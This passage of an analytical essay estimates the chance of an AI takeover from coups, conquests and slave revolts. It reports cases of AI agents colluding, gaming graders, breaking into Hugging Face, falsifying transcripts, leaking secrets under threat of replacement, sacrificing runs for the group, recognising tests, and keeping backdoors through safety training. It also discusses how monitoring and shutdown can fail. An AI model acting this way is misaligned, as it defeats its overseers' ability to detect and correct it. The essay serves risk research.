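His early success did lead to more success, but it also convinced his enemies that he threatened them more than they threatened one another. In the model above, enough of the cities united in time.

### What a count would need

When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, the success rate would be 14% to 25%. But he also mentions dozens of lesser conquerors who did well. If 12 of them also counted as successes, the rate would be 54% to 70%.

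Kokotajlo argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were few chances to fail against anything similar. An expedition that starved in a swamp is indeed weak evidence of how well a small force fights an empire, but it is better evidence of how attackers fare when they set out without knowing what they will find, which Kokotajlo himself lists among the conquerors' handicaps. Albuquerque's record also includes a failure to take Aden in 1513, which meant he never closed the Red Sea to his rivals.

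To count successes and failures properly, a researcher would have to choose expeditions by how they began, such as by including every one that attacked a population at least 100 times its size. The Spanish crown gave many expedition leaders written contracts before they left, so the researcher could start with those and find out how each expedition ended. That list would still leave out Cortés, who sailed without permission. The researcher would also have to decide whether holding a capital for a year counts as success and how to treat repeated attempts. In Yucatán, for example, the Spaniards failed twice before a third campaign in the 1540s gave them control of much of the north.

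Nobody seems to have made such a count. These cases show that small forces have sometimes conquered large societies, but without a count they can't provide a base rate.

### Strangers among divided defenders

Coup plotters come from the army they are trying to win over, and its officers have a good idea of how coups work. The Incas, by contrast, had never seen a horse or heard what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had interviewed Cortés. Atahualpa's attendants came to the meeting with Pizarro unarmed, and after Atahualpa's capture his armies held back because he was still giving orders. The Aztecs had much better intelligence about the Spaniards than Kokotajlo expected, but he thinks they learned how to face cannons and cavalry mostly by losing battles. An AI system could likewise attack in a way its opponents had never thought to prepare for. That advantage would shrink as people studied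 the attack, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether it left them able to use what they learned.

The Tlaxcalans also had different aims from the undecided officers in a coup, most of whom, in Singh's account, want to end up on the same side as the rest of the army. The Tlaxcalans had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and the Spaniards offered them a way to win. A message from Tenochtitlan that everyone was rallying to the emperor would not have won them over, because they feared exactly that.

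Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might therefore look like a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group could win and then find that the advisers were making the decisions. A government that feared a rival state might accept an AI system's help even if it distrusted the system, as the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés despite having reasons to distrust him. The government might also be right that the rival was the greater danger at the time.

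## Where AI systems differ from human plotters

The members of a human conspiracy might each change their minds, as some of Tlaxcala's leaders did in 1520 when they wanted to abandon Cortés, or they might talk or lose their nerve. Many coups and revolts have failed for these reasons. Copies of one AI model are far more alike than soldiers are. Their developers can also read what the copies wrote, run them again and retrain them. Some of these differences would help an AI plot and others would help people stop it, and the evidence for them is uneven.

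### Copies that join or refuse together

The earlier formula for the chance that a plot stays secret, (1 − q)^n, assumes that each plotter decides independently whether to talk. This is roughly reasonable for soldiers, who have different families, debts and consciences. But copies of one model share the same weights, so what one copy does in a situation is strong evidence of what another would do in it.

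Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being the kind that reports plots, and all its copies behave alike. A plot of 1,000 copies then has a 98% chance of staying secret, the same as a plot of ten. If 1,000 people each had an independent 2% chance of talking, their plot would have practically no chance of staying secret.

Copies of the same model can behave differently, because models choose their words partly at random and each copy has its own task and history. If these differences gave each copy an independent 0.1% chance of reporting a plot, there would be only about a 37% chance that none of 1,000 copies reported it. Very large AI plots could therefore leak even if each copy was very unlikely to report them.

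Shared dispositions have a similar effect on who joins. If 100 officers each have an independent 30% chance of joining a coup, about 30 will join, and the chance that more than half do is about one in 100,000. If 100 AI copies have the same 30% chance but all make the same choice, either all of them join or none do. The average is still 30, but the chance of a majority rises to 30%. A copy that knew it was dealing with copies of itself could also guess their choice from its own, while Singh's undecided officers had to rely on broadcasts and rumours.

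Using different models restores some of the independence. Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of five models, and each has an independent 20% chance of being one that would report it. The plot then has a 33% chance of staying secret, compared with 80% for a plot that uses a single model. The difference would be smaller if the companies that made the five models had trained them on similar data in similar ways.

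### Experiments on collusion and reporting

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents (models that act through software tools) influence one another, and that models differ a lot in how they respond. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) describes a preprint by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who ran 17 experiments on six models. The agents had programming tasks with a faulty automated test. Their instructions prohibited getting around the test but allowed them to report it. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that a colleague's shortcut had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work.

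In networks of 256 agents, one planted violation led rule-breaking to rise from 11% to 30% over successive rounds. This resembles Granovetter's crowd, in which each person joins once enough others have. But warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread, which stopped well short of everyone. The model Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

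In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, an engineer at the computer security company Check Point, tested what kind of peer influence works on an AI agent. The agent had to write a financial report that required a file in a forbidden folder, and it could see scripted messages from ten teammates. When the teammates argued for opening the folder, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When the agent instead saw teammates change their minds and open it, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight. This fits Singh's advice that coup leaders should claim success instead of arguing their case.

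AI agents may even settle on a common choice when they gain nothing by it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents came to agree on one of two meaningless options, though nobody rewarded them for agreeing.

Collusion can also continue after the incentive for it ends. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, but were rewarded for accepting the work anyway. Pairs that had begun to approve unchecked work often continued after Cahyono told them the reward had stopped. When Cahyono replaced one agent while the reward was still in place, the remaining agent drew the newcomer into the same behaviour, even if the newcomer was a different model. Adding a second model is therefore weaker protection if the group is already colluding.

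There is less evidence on whether agents inform on one another. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (2026) reports on trials by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to guard a secret key. A forum of other agents offered them help in exchange for the key, and they gave it up in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. Of the 43 agents that gave up the key, only eight told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in its 50 trials, while some cheaper models accounted for many of the leaks.

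These agents confessed their own violations, which is different from betraying a plot. Models can also report wrongdoing by others. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, in tests that encouraged it to act boldly, sometimes emailed outsiders about apparent fraud by the company using it. This doesn't show whether a model would also report its own copies.

### The Hugging Face attack as joint action

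The largest known case of AI agents acting together without permission occurred during a test of hacking skill, not an experiment on collusion. On 7 and 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, break into a practice program through one specified weakness and return a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended.

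METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of one another in a software store they all used. One left a request for help there, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

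Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task within hours, but wrongly believed that the grader would read their records and fail any agent that had found the code in an unintended way. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), said instead that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

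METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled about 60 as joining mainly to learn about the grader and about 30 as joining mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels in detail. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

The agents divided the work. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Coordination sometimes broke down. Some agents overwrote one another's files, and one announced a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

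Many agents made sacrifices to help others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help the group. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and notes that the agents did not free-ride, or leave the risk to others. Marcum and Skarbek thought free-riding held back revolts on the slave ships. If AI agents generally don't free-ride, large groups of them will find it easier to act together than large groups of people do.

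The attack slowed partly by accident. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the other agents did

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, but there is no evidence that they considered joining and refused. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents also joined more often when they had more time to work. An agent with an easy task probably had no reason to look for help. Copies of one model can therefore behave very differently in different circumstances, so they may not all join or all refuse.

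About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack, probably more because of timing than refusal. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active there since at least four hours before the attack began joined it, so at most about 53 of them stayed out.

Few coups persuade 90% of the people who hear about them to join. But the agents on the board had already broken the rules by communicating, so the 90% figure probably overstates how readily a randomly chosen copy of the same model would have joined.

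Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found one that refused to take part for this reason. Others set themselves limits. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulation. Both were probably involved in the wider attack.

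Two people informed on Gabriel's plot in Virginia, but none of the 1,200 agents METR studied alerted humans. METR searched about 1,300 agent records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and others reported problems to the message board instead.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the Virginians knew whom to tell and could expect a reward. Developers could give agents an obvious way to report problems and train them to use it. If agents still stayed silent, their silence would be much stronger evidence of solidarity among copies.

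### Newport's objection

The computer scientist Newport argues in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that the agents were not plotting. He describes an agent as a simple program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the suggestion, adds the result to its next request and repeats. After thousands of rounds, the process is likely to drift from what its users wanted, and he blames the company that ran it unsupervised. The model's written reasoning may be a plausible story that it produced after the fact, shaped by the science fiction in its training data.

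Newport first explained the swarm as a few programs handing out pieces of their own tasks. After reading METR's report, he added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate loops, and that other commentators thought the messages were somewhat expected because the model had been trained to cooperate.

He is right that the incident gives no evidence that the agents wanted to rule anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. His point about written reasoning is also sound, and METR's account of the agents' motives depends heavily on that reasoning.

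But his account of random drift fits poorly with several days of organised work on one problem. The messages, assignments and break-in are on record, however the model described them in its reasoning. One reader of Newport's essay added that describing the agents as having beliefs and goals leads to testable predictions. For instance, if they had not believed that a grader would check their methods, they would probably have submitted their codes and stopped.

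Like plotters, the agents shared an aim that their developer had forbidden and divided up the work, and many knew they were breaking the rules. The incident differs from a coup because none of them was trying to remove or replace anyone in authority. It is better evidence about whether AI agents can organise themselves than about whether they would seek power. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 public posts by what was probably a separate group of agents that also organised themselves, sharing answers to web-search tasks.

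### What developers can inspect

Rulers usually have to guess which officers are loyal, and Singh had to rely on what coup participants remembered afterwards. METR could instead read what agents wrote as they joined the attack, and it estimates that its records cover the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Developers can also put a model in the same situation thousands of times. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, then 3,000 test runs have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A sultan could not test a Mamluk's loyalty this way. AI plots should therefore be harder to hide than human ones, provided someone inspects the models.

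Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were already leaving one another messages, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and replaced it. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the first incident.

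The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account, much as a ruler could not be sure of a palace guard's investigation of itself.

METR could not run the main model again because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the repeated experiments that make AI systems easier to study than coup-plotting officers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.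 Both questions were outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

### Models that notice tests

Repeated testing works only if a model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real situation in 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 tests could then reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance of catching it would fall from 95% to 26%.

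There is good evidence that models can often recognise tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though somewhat worse than people. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer forbidden covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Good test results may therefore partly reflect what a model predicts its developers want to see.

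The July agents knew they were in a test and had read a paper describing it, but they concentrated on fooling the grader they expected. METR found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently in small trials. A model that recognises a test may behave better or try harder to cheat, depending on what it expects the test to measure.

An AI system's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to what influences its behaviour. When a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer in a 2025 Anthropic study, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Laurmaa's agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason for any of its more than 400 violations, although his experiment shows that teammates' behaviour had a large effect. By contrast, one of the Hugging Face agents wrote that its peers were already doing it.

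It is less clear that models' written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to their intentions over time. Many researchers expect this, because penalising bad thoughts may teach a model to stop writing them down. But OpenAI says it tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, and the July agents were very frank about their intentions. Developers could lose this advantage over rulers, but in July 2026 they still had much of it.

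### Shutdown and retraining in place of prison

An officer who joins a failed coup may lose his life. It is unclear what a single copy of a model would lose if its run ended, especially if other copies continued with the same aims. A copy with almost nothing to lose might act on even a small chance of success, as an officer who expects to be purged might.

Some of the July agents fit this description. Organisers looked for volunteers among agents that had little working time left or believed the grader would fail them anyway. One agent reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to sacrifice its run. Another passed its notes to a newer copy that had the same task and much more time.

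Threats may not deter such agents. In AE Studio's trials, some agents learned that they were on their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. 34% of these agents ran an untrusted program that the forum required, compared with 19% of agents who weren't threatened. Finishing the task was the agents' best hope of avoiding replacement, so the result shows the effect of punishing failure. A threat to replace agents that broke the rules might have deterred them better.

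An AI system loses more when its developer shuts down the whole model instead of a single copy. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack and restricted access to their weights.

Developers can also erase AI plotters' memories. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion every time, while wiping only part of it often let the collusion continue. Giving the agents a rule they could satisfy also ended it. When OpenAI replaced the affected system in July, it erased the messages but left the impossible tasks in place, and the agents soon started again.

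Retraining could go further and change the disposition itself, but developers can't be sure that it has, whereas a king who exiles a general knows that the general has gone. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

### Loyalties that come from training

OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI concluded that this cooperation carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. In some training tasks, agents benefited from communicating through improvised channels, so training reinforced that behaviour too. Over one training run, the share of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

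The July agents' loyalty to one another was somewhat like the Mamluks' loyalty to the comrades who had trained beside them. The agents had no shared past of that kind, yet they called one another "peers" and sometimes treated the message board as an authority. Their loyalty competed with their instructions, which nobody at OpenAI had intended, and it seems to have been a side effect of teaching them to be good colleagues.

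Training could also create loyalties that protect people, such as a habit of reporting plots. And an AI system's behaviour can be easier to change than the loyalties of soldiers such as the Mamluks. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models attack computers outside their task. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. But these were preliminary results from the company's own tests, and the models might have behaved better if they recognised that they were being tested.

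### Speed

Luttwak's plotters try to finish before the government can respond. The July agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control of several parts in under 13 hours. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

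How much attackers gain from speed depends heavily on how slowly defenders respond. Suppose an attack takes 13 hours, and defenders have the same chance of responding in each hour. If defenders take eight days on average to respond, the attack finishes first about 93% of the time. If they take six hours on average, it finishes first only 11% of the time.

Defenders can also automate their monitoring. OpenAI offers customers an automatic reviewer but had not been using it in these tests. It later ran the reviewer on a sample of the July records and says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Speed therefore favours AI plotters mainly where people monitor them, and the plotters would still have to wait for anything physical, such as repairs or new chips.

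### Capability that grows between attempts

A colonel whose coup fails usually ends up dead, in prison or in exile, and if he does try again, he is about as capable as he was before. An AI system's successor may be far more capable. Suppose there are five attempts and the first has a 2% chance of success. If each later attempt also has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the chance doubles with each attempt, the overall chance rises to about 51%, but it stays at about 10% if defenders improve enough to keep up.

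Later agents can also acquire what earlier ones learned. OpenAI says the agents that built the July message board came from a model it had trained while earlier agents were using an unauthorised board. On 19 July, agents from a different model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. Deposed officers sometimes leave sympathisers behind too, but those sympathisers can seldom resume the plan within a week.

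Cotra finds the trend alarming. Six months before the July attack, the typical publicly known case involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. Compared with those cases, she writes, the July attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company within another six months. That group could then recruit newer models and gradually take over the company's work.

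Her comparison identifies a real change in scale and cooperation, but the 50% figure is an impression, and there is no agreed way to measure progress towards a takeover. The later steps would also require agents to hide from people for months and care about something beyond a test score, aims that the July agents did not show. Still, success rates in the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests had already risen quickly by 2025, so the agents behind the next attempt may be more capable.

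Past coups offer little guidance on opponents that improve as quickly as AI systems, because human plotters seldom do. A ruler who survives a coup can often use the time afterwards to strengthen his control, but after containing an AI power grab, a developer has to do this while training a more capable model, often with help from the current one.

### The differences compared

| Difference | Part of the historical mechanism it alters | Direction | Strength of evidence |
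|---|---|---|---|
| Copies share dispositions | Leaks, and each plotter's separate choice to join | Makes both very large plots and complete refusals more likely | Moderate: one large incident, in which circumstances also mattered |
| Systems use several different models | Leaks and joining | Helps defenders, but less if collusion has already begun | Moderate: experiments show large differences between models |
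| Agents help one another and seldom report | Free-riding and informers | Helps plotters | Moderate: no agent alerted humans in July, but they had no obvious way to do so |
| Developers can read records and repeat tests | Secrecy, and the ruler's uncertainty about loyalty | Helps defenders, if they look in time | Strong that they can, weak that they will |
| Models notice tests, and their reasoning is incomplete | The value of inspection | Helps plotters | Strong that both happen, weaker on how fast they are getting worse |
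| Shutdown and retraining replace death and prison | Deterrence, and removal after a failure | Weakens deterrence of single copies but makes removal easier | Weak on deterrence, moderate on removal |
| Training creates loyalties | Whom the guards obey | Either, depending on what training rewards | Moderate: OpenAI's account of its own model |
| Agents act at machine speed | The time defenders have to respond | Helps plotters until defenders automate | Strong for computer systems, weak for anything physical |
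| Capability grows between attempts | How much one failure says about the next attempt | Helps plotters unless defences improve as fast | Strong that capability grows, weak on whether defences keep up |

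## Choosing among the comparisons and turning them into a probability

A forecaster who compares an AI power grab to a coup will start from a success rate of about one half. The rate for insurgencies is about a third, and lower if the count includes groups that governments destroyed early. Revolts on slave ships probably succeeded about 1.5% of the time. Nobody has properly counted conquests by small forces, and rough guesses for the Spanish expeditions range from 14% to 70%.

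The choice between coups and slave-ship revolts as the comparison therefore changes the estimated probability more than thirtyfold, far more than any dispute about how to count coups. The differences between AI systems and human plotters don't settle which comparison to use, because one AI system could resemble several kinds of rebel.

### Reference class tennis

Forecasters often use "outside view" to mean ignoring the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. This can work very well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, cites a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by ignoring their plans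 and repeating that answer.

Yudkowsky thinks estimating a probability from past cases works when they differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other. Coups seem to fail that test. They vary a lot, but in all of them people had to persuade other people to join or stand aside, so a coup in Ghana is more like a coup in Chile than either is like a power grab by copies of one AI model.

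When no class passes the test, people may pick one that suits them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". In a dispute about self-improving AI, one blogger compared the idea to prophecies of a new world, which he said had always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the origin of human design, and would expect something even more drastic. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes how one side in such a dispute insists that an example belongs in the class and the other side denies it.

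Yudkowsky had complained about this in 2005. His *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* distinguished choosing analogies to support an argument from looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Hanson replied to the later essay that he had never tried to end the argument. He pointed out that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and that people should judge each abstraction by how well it has worked before. That seems fair, since people can choose a story about how AI would behave to suit their argument, just as they can choose a reference class.

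In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the phrase "outside view". They use it for comparison with a dataset of similar cases, called a reference class, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The other methods can be useful, but calling them the outside view gives them a reputation that reference classes earned. Carlsmith, for example, wrote that he had tried to "hazily" include outside-view doubts in his probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how much those doubts changed them.

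Kokotajlo also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which need fewer cases and weaker similarities than reference classes do. By that standard, a dataset of coups is a reference class for the next coup but only an analogy for an AI power grab, however many coups it contains. The three conquests he discusses are also an analogy, and he acknowledged in his essay on the conquistadors that they prove nothing about AI.

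### Chile in 1973

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* pairs each of six dangers from AI with a historical event. For a sudden loss of control, Chin chose Chile's 1973 coup. President Allende had won 36% of the vote in 1970, and his coalition won 44% in congressional elections six months before the coup, but the military still overthrew him. The dictatorship lasted 17 years, and its forces reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin suggests that an autonomous AI system could one day arrange something similar by coordinating people remotely.

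One coup shows that such a collapse is possible but not how often it happens, and Chin assigns no probabilities.

The comparison is also inexact, because Chin describes sudden loss of control as the work of a single AI agent, whereas the army, navy, air force and national police all took part in the Chilean coup. Chileans had also had a public warning, a failed revolt that left the government no safer. On 29 June 1973 an army officer led tanks against the presidential palace, and General Carlos Prats, the army's commander, put the revolt down within hours. But Prats lost the support of his fellow generals and resigned in August. Augusto Pinochet replaced him and helped lead the coup that succeeded less than three weeks later.

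Chin's example of a gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of May 2010. Trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, and prices rebounded in less than half an hour. A reader who thinks AI resembles the Flash Crash will be much more hopeful about regaining control than one who thinks it resembles Chile.

### Miller's catalogue of precedents

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (James Miller, 2026) lists historical parallels for 13 ways an AI system far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. Its examples of takeover include Cortés and Pizarro, the Normans in 1066, the Manchu conquest of China, the Bolsheviks in 1917 and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. Miller concludes that the losers in such cases repeatedly let a more capable force inside their defences, gave it important powers, and trusted rules or shared interests to restrain it.

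The catalogue shows that this pattern has appeared in very different settings, which is a useful answer to anyone who thinks worries about AI have no precedent. But Miller chose cases that ended badly, so we couldn't use them to estimate how often such arrangements end badly, however many there were. In a comment on the essay, Miller agreed that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

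His account of 1917 illustrates what is missing. The Bolsheviks took over Petrograd's telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations that October, and their divided rivals could not organise a response. But the city had already seen two other apparent bids for power that year. In July the government put down an armed rising that the Bolsheviks had joined, and Lenin went into hiding. At the end of the summer General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the city, and railway workers held up their trains. A count that included all three would have one success and two failures.

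Miller presents Altman as a strategist whom OpenAI's board had the authority to fire but could not keep out. Altman's return could also support a different lesson, that an AI system could win the same kind of fight only if enough people wanted to keep it. Miller reports that more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign and that Microsoft offered to hire them. The board lost because it needed people who refused to work without Altman, much as Kapp needed the strikers in Berlin.

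Miller gives two examples of entrenchment. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, dates from 1989 and has no built-in security, but nobody can switch it off without halting the internet. Governments also rescue banks that are too important to fail. An AI system could become just as hard to remove without any open attempt to seize power, so it wouldn't appear in a dataset of coups.

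### A weighted average

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on one comparison could average several. Suppose she gives coups a weight of 0.3, insurgencies 0.4 and slave revolts 0.3, and uses success rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. The 20% allows for some insurgencies that died before anyone counted them. The average is

0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 23.6%,

or about 24%. These weights are invented, and no evidence favours them over the others in the table.

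| Weight on coups | Weight on insurgencies | Weight on slave revolts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9% |

The rates are uncertain too. If many failures went uncounted, the rates could be 20% for coups, 3% for insurgencies and 1.5% for slave revolts, and the original weights would give an average of 8%. Counting only overt coup attempts, insurgencies with a clear winner and recorded ship revolts gives rates of 54%, 48% and 10%, and an average of 38% with the same weights. The result also depends on the type of average. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence and lowers the original 24% to 15%.

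All of these averages leave out the possibility that an AI power grab will resemble none of the three comparisons. If the forecaster gives that possibility a weight of 0.3 and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the result could be anywhere from 17% to 47%.

Kokotajlo calls this kind of method "foxy aggregation" when people choose the weights by intuition. He thinks it has its uses, but he denies that forecasting tournaments have shown it to be the right general way to combine methods. Here, the calculation is more useful for showing what someone has to believe to reach a given probability than for producing an estimate. For instance, if the rates are 50% for coups and 20% and 2% for the other two comparisons, reaching 40% requires giving coups at least two-thirds of the weight.

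### Twenty attempts instead of one

AI systems might be able to try many times. If each of 20 attempts has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

If people learn from each failure and halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chances are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. These add up to less than 10% however many attempts there are, so the overall chance that at least one succeeds also stays below 10%.

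| Chance of success at the first attempt | Effect of each failure on the next attempt's chance | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 64% |
| 5% | Halves it | 10% |
| 5% | Cuts it by a tenth | 36% |
| 5% | Raises it by a tenth | 96% |
| 1% | None | 18% |
| 10% | Halves it | 19% |

Attackers who start with a 10% chance against fast-learning defenders do about as well as attackers who start with a 1% chance against defenders who learn nothing. The historical datasets measure how often single attempts succeed, but over many attempts, which side learns faster can matter more.

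The historical record does not provide a rate of learning we could use for AI. A list of coups in one country usually mixes different plotters and different rulers, so it's hard to tell who learned what. Individual cases also conflict. Slave traders hired larger crews and built barricades, and many dictators tightened their control after a failed coup. But in Chile, the second attempt succeeded less than 11 weeks after the first failed.

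The 64% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that human defences never work and a 95% chance that they always do. The chance of at least one success would then be 5%, whether there were twenty attempts or one. After a single failure, people could be sure that their defences worked, at least until a more capable system tried.

### A week in one capital

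Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for seven days, whereas permanent disempowerment would have to cover nearly all of humanity and never end. The Chilean coup fell far short of this even within Chile, where voters rejected another term for Pinochet in 1988 and elected a civilian president the following year.

Getting from the 24% average to permanent disempowerment therefore takes several more steps. Suppose a first success has a 50% chance of becoming lasting control of a state, that control has a 20% chance of spreading to nearly the whole world, and worldwide control has a 50% chance of becoming permanent. The overall chance is then about 1%. If each step has a 90% chance instead, the overall chance is about 17%.

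We cannot determine from history which figures to use, because nobody has ever permanently disempowered humanity and hardly anyone has tried. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of success from a record of nothing but failures, gives 1 / (n + 2) after n failures. The chance for the next attempt is 0.2% if all 457 coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's first dataset count as failures to take over the world, but 14% if only five conquerors ever seriously tried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem in forecasts of when AI will match people at most tasks. A model based on variations of Laplace's rule gives dates from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending partly on what counts as a trial.

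Estimates based on the human record might also understate an AI system's chance of keeping control permanently. Dictators die, and their successors often want something different. An AI system that could copy itself unchanged might avoid both problems. It might also gain lasting control gradually, by becoming too useful to remove, and a calculation that starts with the success rate of coups would miss that possibility.

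### The case for starting from base rates

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used reference classes to estimate the chance that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction by 2070. He considered earlier inventions, product defects and the arrival of more intelligent species, among others, but not coups or revolts. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes.

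Much of that range comes from decisions about what belongs in a class. Around half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived. If the class of intelligent newcomers includes only humans, the extinction rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by other great apes, so averaging over all eight great ape species reduces the rate to about 6%. Averaging over 450 primate species reduces it to 0.1%.

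He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. He recommends using reference classes to start a discussion and then adjusting for other arguments, which avoids Yudkowsky's main complaint.

Base rates can also correct for the appeal of a good story. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that most stories about the future are too specific to be probable and tend to involve short, simple chains of causes when reality is more complicated. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, several detailed models may share the same errors, so an estimate from a wider historical record is a useful check on them.

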